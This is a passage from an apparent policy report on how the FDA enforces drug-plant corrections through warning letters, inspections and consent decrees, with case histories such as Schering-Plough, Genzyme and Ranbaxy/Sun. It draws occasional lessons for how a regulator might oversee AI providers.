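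Court cases are rare. *Enforcement Trends* (Farquhar, 2023) reports figures an FDA official presented on 163 inspections with an Official Action Indicated (OAI) result between October 2022 and March 2023.

| What followed | Share of the 163 inspections |
|---|---|
| No enforcement action | 29% |
| Warning letter | 26% |
| Regulatory meeting | 24% |
| Import alert | 19% |
| Unpublished "untitled" letter | 2 cases |
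| Consent decree | 1 case |

Farquhar considers the share with no action unusually high. He mentions a belief that many of these plants made essential medicines, including drugs for COVID-19, and that the FDA did not want to cause shortages. This fits the earlier point that a regulator finds it hard to threaten a supplier the public depends on. Plants that escaped enforcement action may still have faced pressure, since an OAI result alone lets the FDA withhold approvals. By these figures, statistics on warning letters leave out most of the plants the FDA found unacceptable.

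### What it takes to close a case

Under a policy that applies to warning letters sent since September 2009, the FDA closes a letter only after the company has made the corrections and the agency has verified them. The company's own report that it has finished the work is not enough. Verification usually requires another inspection, but the agency can skip the visit if it has other reliable evidence.

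The inspectors must also find no other significant violations, so a company can repair everything in the letter and still fail to get it closed. This condition protects patients, but it makes close-out a poor measure of whether a particular repair worked.

The FDA does not issue a close-out letter if the company has gone out of business or if the violation cannot be corrected afterwards. It may also decline to issue one if the company has merely stopped the activity in question. It is similarly cautious about sellers who remove an illegal claim from a website, because they can easily put it back. An AI provider that has switched off a flawed feature is in a similar position, because it can switch the feature back on.

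If an inspection after close-out shows that a correction was inadequate or has lapsed, the FDA treats the violation as serious and may act without further notice. Close-out figures do not measure how often drug plants fall back into violation.

### How long cases stay open

In *Inside Warning Letters* (October 2025), Véronique Li and Jeffrey Gibbs, who work at a law firm in Washington, reviewed 3,678 warning letters the FDA had issued since January 2020. They found close-out letters for only 431 of them, or 11.7%, and those cases took an average of 486 days to close. The share was 17.8% in 2011, soon after the close-out policy began.

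The 88% figure covers letters about every kind of product the FDA regulates, so it doesn't show how many drug plants failed to fix the problems the agency found. The FDA's tobacco centre sent 1,237 of the letters, about a third, and the manual exempts letters to tobacco retailers from the usual close-out procedure. Among the other letters, at most 17.7% were closed, which would be the share if none of the 431 closed letters concerned tobacco. The drug centre sent 877 letters, but many of these had nothing to do with factories. On one day in September 2025 it sent 66, mostly to online pharmacies and sellers of compounded drugs.

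Recent letters also had little time to close. Li and Gibbs found no close-out for any letter from 2025, and at least 476 of the letters date from that year. Leaving those out raises the overall share closed to about 13.5%. The average of 486 days makes closure look faster than it is, because it leaves out letters that are still open, including any from 2021.

Li and Gibbs also calculated that the FDA took an average of 124 days to send a warning letter after an inspection or other review. They compare this with the manual, which gives field staff 15 working days to recommend a letter and the reviewing centre another 15 to decide. The average is well over those limits, but for human drug inspections the manual refers staff to a separate agreement. That agreement is the source of the six-month target, so a drug company can expect to wait about half a year for a letter.

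The annual reports required by section 902 of a 2017 law give better figures on drug plants. They cover plants named in a pending drug application. The table combines the FDA's fiscal 2024 report and its report for 2022 with 2017 figures reported by the professional society RAPS.

| Median days | Warning letter | Import alert | Regulatory meeting | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 483 to action, 2017 | 191 | no cases | 169 | not given |
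| Form 483 to action, 2022 | 177 | 126 | 173 | 30 |
| Form 483 to action, fiscal 2024 | 183 | 159 | 168 | 27 |
| Action to resolution, fiscal 2024 | 1,722 | 1,455 | 967 | 23 |

The time the FDA takes to act has changed little and is close to its six-month target, but resolving the problems afterwards takes far longer. Half of the warning letters resolved in fiscal 2024 had been open for at least 1,722 days, or 4.7 years. Import alerts lasted a median of four years, and plants whose managers had attended a regulatory meeting took 2.6 years to return to an acceptable status. These companies had more reason than most to hurry, because each plant was named in an application awaiting approval.

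The 486-day and 1,722-day figures differ largely because they cover different cases. Li and Gibbs include sellers who only had to change a label or a website, and their oldest letters date from January 2020. A case that took 1,722 days and closed by the end of September 2024 must have begun by 13 January 2020, so roughly half of the letters behind the FDA's median are too old to be in Li and Gibbs' sample.

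The pandemic also makes the FDA's figure hard to interpret. The agency largely stopped inspecting drug plants in March 2020 and had largely resumed by March 2022. A company that finished its repairs in mid-2020 could have waited two years for the FDA to inspect them. With only 23 cases divided among three kinds of action, a few such delays could change the medians a lot.

The most serious limitation for anyone setting a deadline is that these figures combine the time the company spent on repairs with the time it then waited for the FDA. A median of 4.7 years could mean four years of building work followed by a prompt inspection, or one year of work and a very long wait. The FDA does not publish the two periods separately. It acknowledges that some companies choose not to make the repairs or never make them adequately, and the medians exclude those cases because they never end.

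### The shortage of inspectors

Some of the delay probably comes from a shortage of inspectors. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FDA carried out 1,065 inspections of drug manufacturers in fiscal 2023 (621 foreign and 444 domestic), 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019. Its list of plants subject to inspection has more than 4,000 entries. If the FDA spread its inspections evenly, it would reach each plant about once every four years, and some of those inspections are for approving new drugs.

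The FDA uses a risk model to choose which plants to inspect, so it visits some more often than others. It warns against treating a long gap since the last routine inspection as a sign of poor quality. It also accepts inspections by some foreign regulators in place of its own. Still, each return visit to a plant with an open warning letter takes investigators away from a plant they may not have visited for years.

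The GAO found that the FDA had reduced its vacancies by late 2021, but investigators then generally left faster than the agency could replace them. Many of those who remained were relatively inexperienced. The FDA attributed the departures to frequent and difficult travel, pay, insufficient training, heavy workloads and the strain on home life. It had plans to address pay and training but had not fully addressed the other causes, partly because reducing travel and workloads could leave it unable to do the inspections it needs.

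The number of inspections did not recover the following year. The FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* counts 989 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2024, down from more than 1,300 in fiscal 2019, though this count is narrower than the GAO's. For fiscal 2025, the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments FY 2025* lists 3,377 routine inspections and 355 for-cause inspections for drugs and medical devices combined. For-cause inspections follow a complaint or other reason for concern, and the GAO's definition includes visits to follow up earlier enforcement. If the FDA also counted those visits as for-cause, it made at most 355 follow-up visits that year.

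Slow checking can weaken a company's reason to make repairs, because strict treatment works in Harrington's model only if companies have a realistic chance of getting out of it. Li and Gibbs expect that most companies with open warning letters will never have them closed, and blame both unfinished corrections and the FDA's limited resources. A company that believes this may still repair its plant to win a drug approval or get an import alert lifted, but the hope of a close-out letter will give it little extra reason to do so.

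### What an open letter means

An open warning letter shows that the FDA found significant violations and has not formally accepted their correction. The plant may still be making drugs under the same bad conditions. It may also have finished its repairs a year ago and be waiting for an inspector, or have passed on every point in the letter and failed on a new one. Some companies with open letters no longer exist. A patient or hospital cannot tell from the letter alone which of these is true of a particular plant. For the same reason, the low close-out rate is not an estimate of how many repairs failed.

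A close-out letter is better evidence, because someone outside the company has normally checked the work, but it applies only to the plant as it was when checked. Closed cases are also a favourable sample, since they exclude companies that gave up or never made an adequate repair.

The FDA could make its records much more informative by publishing the date each company declared its repairs finished, the date of the next inspection and the result for each violation. Anyone could then tell slow repairs from slow checking, and failed repairs from new problems. An AI regulator could record the same three things from its first case. If it employs enough testers, it should also be able to check repairs sooner than the FDA, because they can run a held-out test without travelling to a factory.

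## Statistical studies of whether drug plants stay compliant

A regulator choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day deadline would want to know how each affects recurrence, the return of a violation after someone has declared it fixed. To measure this, researchers would need to compare similar plants with similar faults, some on short deadlines and some on long ones, and check them all a few years later. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers can't make the comparison from the FDA's records, because every company has the same time to reply and proposes its own repair dates. A company with a harder repair will usually propose a later date, so if recurrence was more common after long schedules, the difficulty of the repairs could be the reason.

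Researchers have measured how inspections affect drug plants' compliance, and whether a harsh result has more effect than a mild one. Their studies provide little evidence about deadlines but a good deal about how long a plant keeps to the rules after an inspection.

### Why a simple count of repeat violations misleads

The obvious method, counting how many plants with an OAI result (the FDA's worst) get another, can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 1,200 sound plants fail 5% of their inspections, through bad luck or a severe investigator, and 80 poor plants fail half of theirs. One round of inspections produces 100 OAI results, 60 at sound plants and 40 at poor ones. None of the 100 plants repairs anything.

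| What happens next | Plants that fail again | Apparent recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA inspects each plant once more | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| The FDA inspects each plant three more times | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| Twenty poor plants close, and the FDA inspects the rest once | 13 of 80 | 16% |

When each of the 100 plants is inspected once more, 77 pass. A group chosen for one bad result includes many members that were merely unlucky, and these usually do better the next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. An official who overlooked this might conclude that most of the corrections had worked.

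Closer scrutiny raises the recorded recurrence rate even when the plants are the same. With three inspections, each plant has three chances to fail, so recorded recurrence nearly doubles. The FDA does watch past violators more closely. In early results from Jeffrey Macher of Georgetown University, reported by the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, plants were 13% more likely to be inspected if they had received an OAI result.

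Closures lower the figure, because a plant that has shut cannot fail an inspection. Clinical research, a related setting, shows how large this effect can be. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) followed 90 people who were running drug trials when the agency sent them OAI letters between 2010 and 2015. By the follow-up, 63 had stopped. Seventeen had retired or resigned, the FDA had disqualified eight, two had moved to lesser roles and one had died. The other 35 gave no plans for future trials.

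The FDA inspected the remaining 27 again. None received another OAI result, 16 had a clean inspection, and 11 had milder violations. Nine of those 11 repeated a kind of violation named in their original letter. Recurrence was 33% among the people who carried on, or 10% of all 90 if the 63 who left count as successes. Neither figure shows what those 63 would have done if they had stayed.

The result also depends on what counts as the same violation. Seven of the 11 had again departed from the trial's plan, but only five had repeated the same specific violation, such as enrolling patients who did not qualify. Jung and colleagues judged the repeated violations too minor for further action, and cautioned that an inspection shows compliance only at one point in time.

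Because drug plants' cases often stay open for years, a plant that fails two inspections in a row may have let a good repair lapse, or it may never have finished the repair. Only a lapse is recurrence, and inspection results alone do not show which happened.

### How compliance slips between inspections

*Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) is the best-known study of what happens after an inspector leaves. It used FDA inspection records from the worldwide drug industry to measure how well each plant kept to its operational routines over time. These routines are the repeated steps by which a plant maintains product quality.

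The researchers found that adherence tended to decay between inspections, that this decay was widespread, and that an FDA inspection halted it. They call the decay "process entropy", by analogy with the tendency of physical systems towards disorder. An inspection that halts the decay may not restore all the compliance a plant has already lost.

Mergers appeared to cause decay, and acquisitions appeared to halt it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explained that in a merger, managers compete for control, employees fear for their jobs, and the company has product lines to combine or drop. In an acquisition, a larger and healthier company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality control. Buyers might also pick plants that were about to improve anyway, which would make acquisitions look more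 helpful than they are.

The rate of decay varied a lot from plant to plant. The Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) reports that companies with several plants tended to have less decay than companies with one. An editorial in Pharma Manufacturing on the same research adds that the plants with the best records had senior managers who enforced the routines even under serious cost or delivery pressure and ran their own internal checks. The economist Richard Manning, commenting for the institute, objected that the study could not show how to prevent such lapses. He wanted to know whether thin profit margins made generic drug makers worse, and noted that the data did not allow comparisons beyond the US and Europe.

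The decay has two plausible explanations, and the finding fits both. Anand says people "inevitably get complacent", in which case reminders and mock inspections might be enough to prevent the decay. David Ridley, an economist at Duke University, points instead to fierce competition among generic drug makers, which rewards cutting quality "especially if no one is watching". Similarly, in Harrington's model, a company with moderate costs complies under strict scrutiny and stops when the scrutiny ends. If Ridley is right, a mock inspection will achieve little, because the managers already know what they are neglecting.

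*Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft paper by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, gives a rough idea of how quickly compliance declines. It uses 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003 to estimate how various factors, including the number of days since the previous inspection, changed the chance of an OAI result. For a plant with a 10% chance of an OAI result one year after its last inspection, the main estimate implies a chance of about 11.8% after four years. If the plant's previous inspection had ended in an OAI result, the same 10% would become about 17%. By these figures, a plant's record predicts its next result much better than the time since its last inspection does.

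Both numbers should be treated with caution. The FDA tended to return sooner to plants with bad records. The model adjusts for a plant's last result, but if it omits other warning signs the FDA acted on, it will make decay look slower than it is. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when the model adjusts for lasting differences between plants. According to the text, the effect of time disappears, but it remains in the results table. The draft also describes more than half of the inspections as return visits after an OAI result. That share is hard to believe for the FDA's worst grade, and the data may include milder findings as well.

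### The pandemic pause

The FDA's halt to most foreign inspections in 2020 looked like a good test of whether compliance declines when plants go uninspected. The agency normally decides which plants wait longest, but the pause affected good and bad plants alike. If compliance does decline, investigators should have found more violations when they returned.

Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023), in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, compared inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that citations rose sharply, even though every plant now had advance notice of a visit. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in an "Official Action Indicated" (OAI) result. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* that both shares had doubled by 2021.

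However, the FDA had also changed which plants it visited. The plants it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as those it did not inspect, and Cuddy and colleagues thought this might explain the increase.

Inspecting more plants with a bad history probably explains only part of the rise in the OAI share. Suppose that before the pandemic 20% of inspected plants had a bad history, and that 30% of those plants and 10% of the others received an OAI result. The overall OAI share would be 14%, the same as the domestic figure for 2019. If the FDA then doubled the proportion of plants with a bad history to 40%, the OAI share would rise to 18%, well short of 28%. Doubling that proportion can double the OAI share only if plants with a clean history never receive an OAI result. Either the FDA was also selecting plants on other signs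 of trouble, such as complaints, or some plants had got worse.

Cuddy and colleagues also found that plants complied less with the rules the longer they had gone without an inspection, which agrees with the earlier work. The pause in inspections lasted much longer than travel restrictions can explain. In 2022 the FDA still made 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones than in 2019, although its overall budget and staffing had remained steady. According to *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections of Foreign Drug Manufacturers*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the number of days spent inspecting had recovered, but investigators were visiting fewer plants. Mexico reopened to travellers in 2020, but the FDA did not inspect a drug plant there until 2022.

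### Results depend on who inspects

A plant's record can change because a different investigator inspected it. In Macher and colleagues' data, 783 investigators carried out the inspections, and some were far stricter than others at comparable plants. About 18% of the investigators they examined differed measurably from the average. Those investigators raised the chance of an OAI result by 17 percentage points on average, and the strictest raised it by 44. Given the doubts about how the draft counts OAI results, the finding that investigators differ is more reliable than the estimates of how much they differ.

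Training and practice explained some of the difference. Investigators who had taken the FDA's course on sterilisation were more likely to give an OAI result, and those who had taken its course on making active ingredients were less likely. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was about 20 percentage points more likely to give that result than one who had done five. Inspections done the year before that made no such difference, perhaps because investigators forget skills they have not used recently.

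Differences between investigators can distort any count of recurrence. If a lenient investigator passes a plant in 2024 and a strict one fails it in 2026, the record shows a relapse even if nothing in the plant has changed. If the strict investigator comes first, the record shows a successful correction.

Sending the same person each time would remove that problem but create another. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied seven years of inspections at medical device factories, which the FDA also regulates. They looked at product recalls after each inspection because recalls are harder to manipulate than violation counts, which might fall because the plant has improved or because the investigator has become less attentive.

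The result of an investigator's first visit to a plant was a reliable guide to later recalls, but results became unreliable as the investigator came to know the plant. Whatever the result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator lets the plant relax its standards.

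The figure for third visits rests on much less data than the others. Of the 4,767 inspections in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, 3,197 were first visits, 1,285 were second visits and only 171 were third visits. Still, the pattern supports the researchers' proposal to rotate investigators. The FDA already tries to vary who visits each drug plant, to keep investigators from growing too close to the companies. But manufacturers and investigators told Macher and colleagues that this makes decisions look inconsistent and makes companies reluctant to improve a process that the last investigator accepted.

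If an AI regulator's testers score a model by judgment, the regulator will need several testers who score some of the same cases. Otherwise, when a score gets worse, it can't tell whether the model has relapsed or a new tester is just stricter.

### Whether a harsh result improves a plant

A regulator may hesitate to give a plant its worst inspection result for fear of interrupting the supply of medicines. In 2016 the GAO found that unfavourable results were associated with later drug shortages. This seemed to confirm the fear, since a plant making many corrections might well produce less.

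Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*. They argue that poor underlying quality causes both OAI results and shortages. A badly run plant is more likely to receive an OAI result and also more likely to break down or spoil its batches, so the two would appear together even if OAI results prevented some shortages.

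The researchers used a method called instrumental variables to separate cause from coincidence. It relies on an instrument, which is something that changes a plant's chance of an OAI result but has no other connection with shortages. An investigator's strictness could serve as an instrument if investigators were assigned to plants at random.

If the FDA randomly assigned strict investigators to 1,000 plants and lenient ones to another 1,000, the two groups of plants would start out about equally good.

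| Invented figures | Strict investigators | Lenient investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Plants inspected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OAI results | 120 | 40 |
| Plants with a shortage in the next year | 100 | 140 |

The strict group has 80 more OAI results and 40 fewer shortages. If strictness affects shortages only through OAI results, every two extra OAI results prevented one shortage. Suppose that 40 of the 160 plants with an OAI result had a shortage (25%), as did 200 of the other 1,840 plants (11%). Someone who compared only those two percentages would see what the GAO saw and conclude that OAI results caused shortages, when they had reduced them.

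Wang and colleagues found that OAI results lowered the risk of a shortage, and that harsher results lowered it more than milder ones. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an account from the business school where two of the researchers work, plants with an OAI result were 96.4% less likely to have a shortage over the following 12 months, and plants with a "voluntary action indicated" result were 77.2% less likely. The team used about 20 years of FDA inspection records and a list of shortages kept by pharmacists.

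An effect of 96.4% is remarkably large, and the estimate is valid only if the instrument affects shortages solely through the OAI result. In the invented example, a strict investigator might also frighten managers into better maintenance without giving an OAI result, and the method would then attribute improvements caused by the visit to the result. The method also measures the effect only on borderline plants, whose result depends on the instrument, and not on plants so bad that any investigator would fail them.

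Less frequent shortages are good evidence that OAI results do not usually restrict supply, but they do not show that the violations stayed fixed. A plant can falsify its cleaning logs and still deliver every order on time, and shortages can also occur at compliant plants that run out of a raw material.

The 12-month window also makes it hard to tell whether repairs last. FDA cases often stay open much longer than that, so many of the plants in the study would still have been under pressure when the 12 months ended. The relapse that Harrington's model predicts would come only after the regulator relaxed.

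### How long a correction can be trusted

None of this evidence supports a standard figure for how long a correction lasts. The closest estimate comes from a 2020 study by Wu and Wang of US plants that make generic drugs. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities to Better Mitigate Drug Shortages?* (Kosmas and Ergun, 2023) reports that study as finding that more frequent inspections improved quality, though each additional inspection helped less. The extra inspections reduced recalls most at plants that the FDA had previously inspected less than once every two years. This suggests that after more than two years without an inspection, quality at a typical plant can decline enough to affect patients. US law required inspections at least every two years, which the FDA struggled to achieve, until Congress removed the requirement in 2012.

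However, two years should not be treated as a guarantee, because plants differ so much. A correction may last much longer at a plant with attentive managers, or fail within months at one that has just merged with a competitor. The FDA's risk model, which includes a plant's record and the time since its last inspection, makes better use of scarce investigators than a fixed interval does. Siemsen would add an inspection whenever a plant merges.

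Stricter enforcement also has limits. Wu and Wang found that cost concerns can lead high-risk plants to close instead of making the required repairs. A closure ends the violations but may cause a drug shortage.

The studies agree most strongly that a passed inspection becomes weaker evidence of compliance over time, but they agree much less on how quickly this happens. None of them follows plants from a verified correction to the return of the same violation, which is the evidence a regulator setting deadlines would most want. The statistics do not indicate whether a longer deadline produces lasting repairs or only postpones them.

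An AI model's weights do not change between updates, but the provider's staff can grow careless, as a cleaning crew can. They may stop adding new cases to a safety test or release a small update without running it, or the one engineer who knew why a filter rule existed may leave. A regulator that has verified a correction should therefore check the staff's routines again at intervals, and also after a merger or a large reorganisation, even if the model has passed every test so far.

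## Company histories under warning letters and court-ordered schedules

Consent decrees reveal more about the effects of deadlines than the FDA's ordinary cases, in which the agency rarely sets a date for a repair. A company under a decree has to finish specified work by specified dates and may owe money for every day it is late. Companies seldom satisfy these agreements quickly. BioPharm International (2004) counted only one company, Vintage, that had met all the requirements of a decree in the previous ten years. It also estimated that Warner-Lambert's decree had cost that company nearly $1bn since 1993, mostly through abandoned products, delayed approvals and repairs, compared with a fine of only $10m.

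### Schering-Plough: 212 dated steps

The US drug company Schering-Plough had manufacturing problems at four plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico in the late 1990s. The FDA sent warning letters and inspected the plants again, and in May 2002 the company agreed to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*. The company had to recall two medicines immediately and submit a work plan for each plant within 90 days, with a date for every significant step. It also had to validate its manufacturing again by showing, for each drug, that the process reliably made a product that met its specification.

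The company proposed the dates, and the FDA had to agree to them. After that, each late step could cost the company $15,000 per business day for as long as it kept selling drugs from the plant. The company could ask for more time, but normally had to do so at least 60 days before the deadline and show good cause.

One late step would have cost about $3.75m over a full year, which is not much for a large drug company, but payments for different steps added up, to a limit of $50m a year from 2003 to 2005 and $175m in all. Two other penalties were heavier. If a drug's process was still uncertified six months after its due date, the company generally had to stop making the drug. After the last date in the validation timetable, the FDA could also claim 24.6% of the net sales of every uncertified drug, so the penalty was largest for the drugs that earned the company most during the delay.

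Outside experts did much of the checking. Schering-Plough hired and paid them, but their only other financial ties to the company could be indirect holdings such as mutual funds. They certified each validated process, and if they could not, they had to send their reasons to the FDA and the company at the same time. Until the experts had certified that a plant's work plan was complete, a batch with an out-of-specification test result could leave the plant only if an expert had approved the company's investigation of it.

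The recall covered two faulty products, while the validation work addressed the procedures that could produce more. The court also ordered changes in management. The company had to station at least one full-time monitor at each plant for three years, and the monitors reported to the chief executive every month. These changes mattered because problems had occurred at four plants in two places under the same senior managers.

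By October 2003, 39% of the way from the decree to the final deadline, Schering-Plough had finished 64 of 222 steps (29%), according to Pink Sheet's *Schering GMPs* (2003). In January 2006 the company announced that it had completed all 212 steps and 30 validation actions due by 31 December 2005. The number of steps had fallen by ten, perhaps because the decree allowed revisions. The outside experts and the FDA still had to review the work. A court later dissolved the decree, and the company said the FDA had not opposed this, according to Pink Sheet's *Schering exits manufacturing consent decree*. Merck bought Schering-Plough in 2009, so any later inspection of the plants also reflects how Merck ran them.

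The company paid the US Treasury $500m, equal to three years of profits from the drugs concerned, according to AVMA's *Schering-Plough agrees to pay FDA $500 million and bring factories into compliance* (2002). The FDA also delayed the launch of the company's new allergy drug, Clarinex, by a year. Shareholders who said the company had been slow to disclose the problems later received $165m, according to The Gold Sheet's *A decade later, GMP problems cost Schering-Plough another $165 million*. The threatened penalty of $15,000 a day was much smaller than these sums, and was probably a minor reason to finish on time.

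### Genzyme: a payment for each drug affected

Genzyme, which made drugs for rare genetic diseases, signed a consent decree in 2010. The government alleged that the company's plant in Allston, Massachusetts, broke manufacturing rules and produced drugs of the wrong strength or of lower purity or quality than claimed. The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, gave an outside expert 120 days to inspect the plant and 20 more to report. Genzyme then had 45 days to submit a plan with numbered and dated steps. Six months could therefore pass before the company proposed its repair dates. PharmTech reported that Genzyme expected the repairs themselves to take two to three years.

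A late step could cost Genzyme $15,000 per business day for each drug it affected, up to $15m a year. The FDA had allowed Genzyme to keep making four drugs at Allston, so one step that affected all four and ran a full year late would reach the limit, and a second late step that year would cost nothing extra. After the plan's last date, the FDA could also claim 18.5% of the revenue from drugs that Genzyme put into vials at Allston, and the yearly limit did not apply to this.

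Genzyme planned to move vial filling to other plants, and if it missed the dates for the move, the FDA could claim the same 18.5%. The move would remove the faulty filling operation from Allston but would not correct anything else there, so the expert also had to assess the plant's written procedures, quality department and management controls.

The outside expert was Quantic, a consultancy that was already working for Genzyme. The decree allowed the same firm to inspect the plant, certify the repairs and then audit them for five years. This is a weakness because a firm that finds a failed repair in the fourth year may have to admit that its own certificate was wrong.

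The decree contained two safeguards against a lenient expert. Quantic's inspection and audit reports had to go to the FDA and Genzyme at the same time. And if the expert approved a late step that the FDA then rejected, Genzyme owed the daily payment for the whole period since the expert's approval. Under Schering-Plough's decree, payments for a wrongly approved step usually began only when the company heard about the problem, so Genzyme had more reason to want a strict expert. Suppose the FDA rejects a step 60 business days after the expert approved it, and the company needs another 40 to fix it. Genzyme would owe $1.5m per drug for the 100 days, while a company under Schering-Plough's terms would owe $600,000 for the last 40.

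The FDA also limited who could receive one of the drugs, Thyrogen, which is used in treating and monitoring thyroid cancer. Genzyme could supply it only to US customers who signed a certificate and passed on a letter describing which patients needed it. A regulator could restrict a flawed AI model in a similar way, by allowing it only for uses that have no good substitute.

Genzyme paid $175m at the start, plus the costs of the experts and the FDA's inspections. It could ask the court to end the decree after five years of continuous compliance, which it estimated would be in 2017 or 2018 at the earliest. Sanofi bought the company in 2011. The decree is a useful example of how to write a schedule, but its terms are not evidence that the repairs lasted.

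### Ranbaxy: a decree that spread to other plants

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave the FDA false information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* describes backdated tests, results for samples that did not exist, contamination risks and missing production records. The FDA sent a warning letter about one of the company's Indian plants in 2006. In 2008, it sent letters about two more and stopped imports from two sites. The consent decree followed in January 2012.

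The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland gave Ranbaxy 30 days to hire an outside data expert and 75 days to set up a telephone line for reporting violations. The company had 120 days to open an office of data reliability, whose head could block any drug application. The expert had four years to audit every application containing data from the two main Indian plants. Ranbaxy would automatically lose any application not audited by then.

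A violation could cost Ranbaxy $15,000 plus another $15,000 for each day it continued, up to $10m a year for all violations. One that lasted a whole year would cost about $5.5m. A single untrue statement in a drug application could cost $3m, up to a separate limit of $30m a year. One false statement could therefore cost as much as being about 200 days late, which gave the company a reason to report bad results honestly.

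These measures were meant to correct how the company was managed. Withdrawing a false application removes one set of bad data, but the people who produced it can produce more. Ranbaxy also had to take authority over FDA-regulated matters away from anyone who had knowingly directed or condoned false data.

The 2012 decree let the FDA add any other Ranbaxy plant where it found violations. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the agency added a plant at Mohali in September 2013 and one at Toansa in January 2014, and barred both from making drugs for the US market. It acted on Toansa 12 days after issuing the Form 483, whereas a plant that is not under a decree usually gets a warning letter after about six months. The FDA was slower with Mohali, which it added nine months after the plant's second Form 483.

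Under the decree, Ranbaxy gave up 27 approvals for generic drugs (Gaffney, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*, 2012). It also lost its claim to a period of exclusive generic sales on three other applications (FDAnews, *Ranbaxy Forfeits Exclusivity for Three ANDAs Under Consent Decree*, 2012). In May 2013 it pleaded guilty to felony charges and paid $500m in penalties, RAPS reported.

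### Sun Pharma and the return of backdating at Mohali

Another Indian company, Sun Pharmaceutical Industries, completed its merger with Ranbaxy in March 2015 and took on the decree. The FDA allowed the Mohali plant to resume production for the US in March 2017, three and a half years after the ban, but kept it under the decree.

Investigators found serious violations there in August 2022. The FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023) reports that an employee had recorded taking water samples at times when, according to door records, that person was in another building. Clonazepam tablets contained traces of clozapine, an antipsychotic made on the same equipment, and Sun had not found the source. The company had also rejected 17 batches of another drug in two and a half years. It changed the process in September 2021, but this did not solve the problem, and it kept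 making the drug.

Some employees had also backdated records, a practice that had helped bring about the 2012 decree. The chief data reliability officer, a post the decree had created, received a report of two incidents in January 2020. The officer interviewed the accused employees, assessed the affected product and started training. The FDA objected that the officer had not interviewed several quality reviewers or established how much backdating had happened earlier. Another report of backdating from the same period was not thoroughly investigated either.

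The court-ordered office was still operating under a new owner, and it received the reports. Its staff dealt with the two reported incidents but did not find out how widespread the practice was. The FDA found the same weakness in CareFusion's investigations.

The decree also required an outside auditor to visit a reopened plant twice in the first year and then once a year for at least four more. If those audits followed the March 2017 reopening on schedule, the backdating took place while an auditor was visiting regularly. An auditor who comes once a year may easily miss a false date. Comparing the records with the door system exposed the false water samples. An AI regulator could similarly compare a provider's account of its safety tests with computer logs of when they ran.

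The decree's long duration was useful. A company could ask for release after 60 months of continuous compliance. Counted from Mohali's reopening, that period would have ended in March 2022, five months before the inspection. With a two-year limit, the FDA might have had to start again with a warning letter.

Instead the FDA ordered Sun to hire an independent expert before releasing any more batches for the US. The expert had to watch the manufacture and testing of every drug intended for the US and certify each batch for at least 12 months. In April 2023, more than eight months after the inspection, Sun announced that it was pausing the release of batches, according to Business Today's *Sun Pharma temporarily halts shipments from Mohali facility* (2023). In mid-2026 the FDA's list of actions had no later entry for Mohali, so the list does not show whether the plant has satisfied the agency.

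Mohali is a fairly clear case of violations recurring at the company as a whole. It is less clear that they recurred at the plant itself, because the violations the government described in 2012 occurred at several Ranbaxy sites and Mohali had changed owners since then.

### Repeated warnings without a decree

Most companies with repeated violations never sign a decree. Akorn, a US company that made eye drops and other sterile drugs, received warning letters about a plant in Illinois in January 2019 and a plant in New Jersey that June. *FDA Warns Akorn for Repeat Violations* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the New Jersey plant could not ensure its data were accurate and had left investigations open for up to 19 months. The FDA cited "repeated failures at multiple sites" and held senior management responsible.

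Investigators inspected the New Jersey plant in the summer of 2018, before the FDA sent the letter about Illinois, so Akorn could not yet have applied that letter's lessons there. The second letter therefore does not show that a repair had failed. The two cases do suggest a weakness in how the company ran its plants, and fixing the cited items one plant at a time would probably have missed it.

Akorn faced no set payments for delay, but its data problems led to the collapse of its planned merger with Fresenius Kabi. The company closed in February 2023 and filed for liquidation, so it is impossible to know whether its repairs would have lasted.

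Sun's plant at Dadra, which was not under the decree, provides better evidence of recurrence because the same plant, under the same owner, received two formal warnings and still had the same kinds of fault at a later inspection. RAPS reports that a warning letter to the plant repeated criticisms from two earlier ones, about poor investigations of failed batches in 2017 and poorly cleaned equipment in 2019.

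### Banned factories that could still sell some drugs

An import ban puts strong pressure on a factory unless patients need its drugs. Sun's plant at Halol, which never belonged to Ranbaxy, received warning letters in December 2015 and December 2022. The FDA also stopped the plant's exports to the US in December 2022 but exempted 14 drugs that it considered medically necessary and at risk of shortage. They included treatments for cancer, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease.

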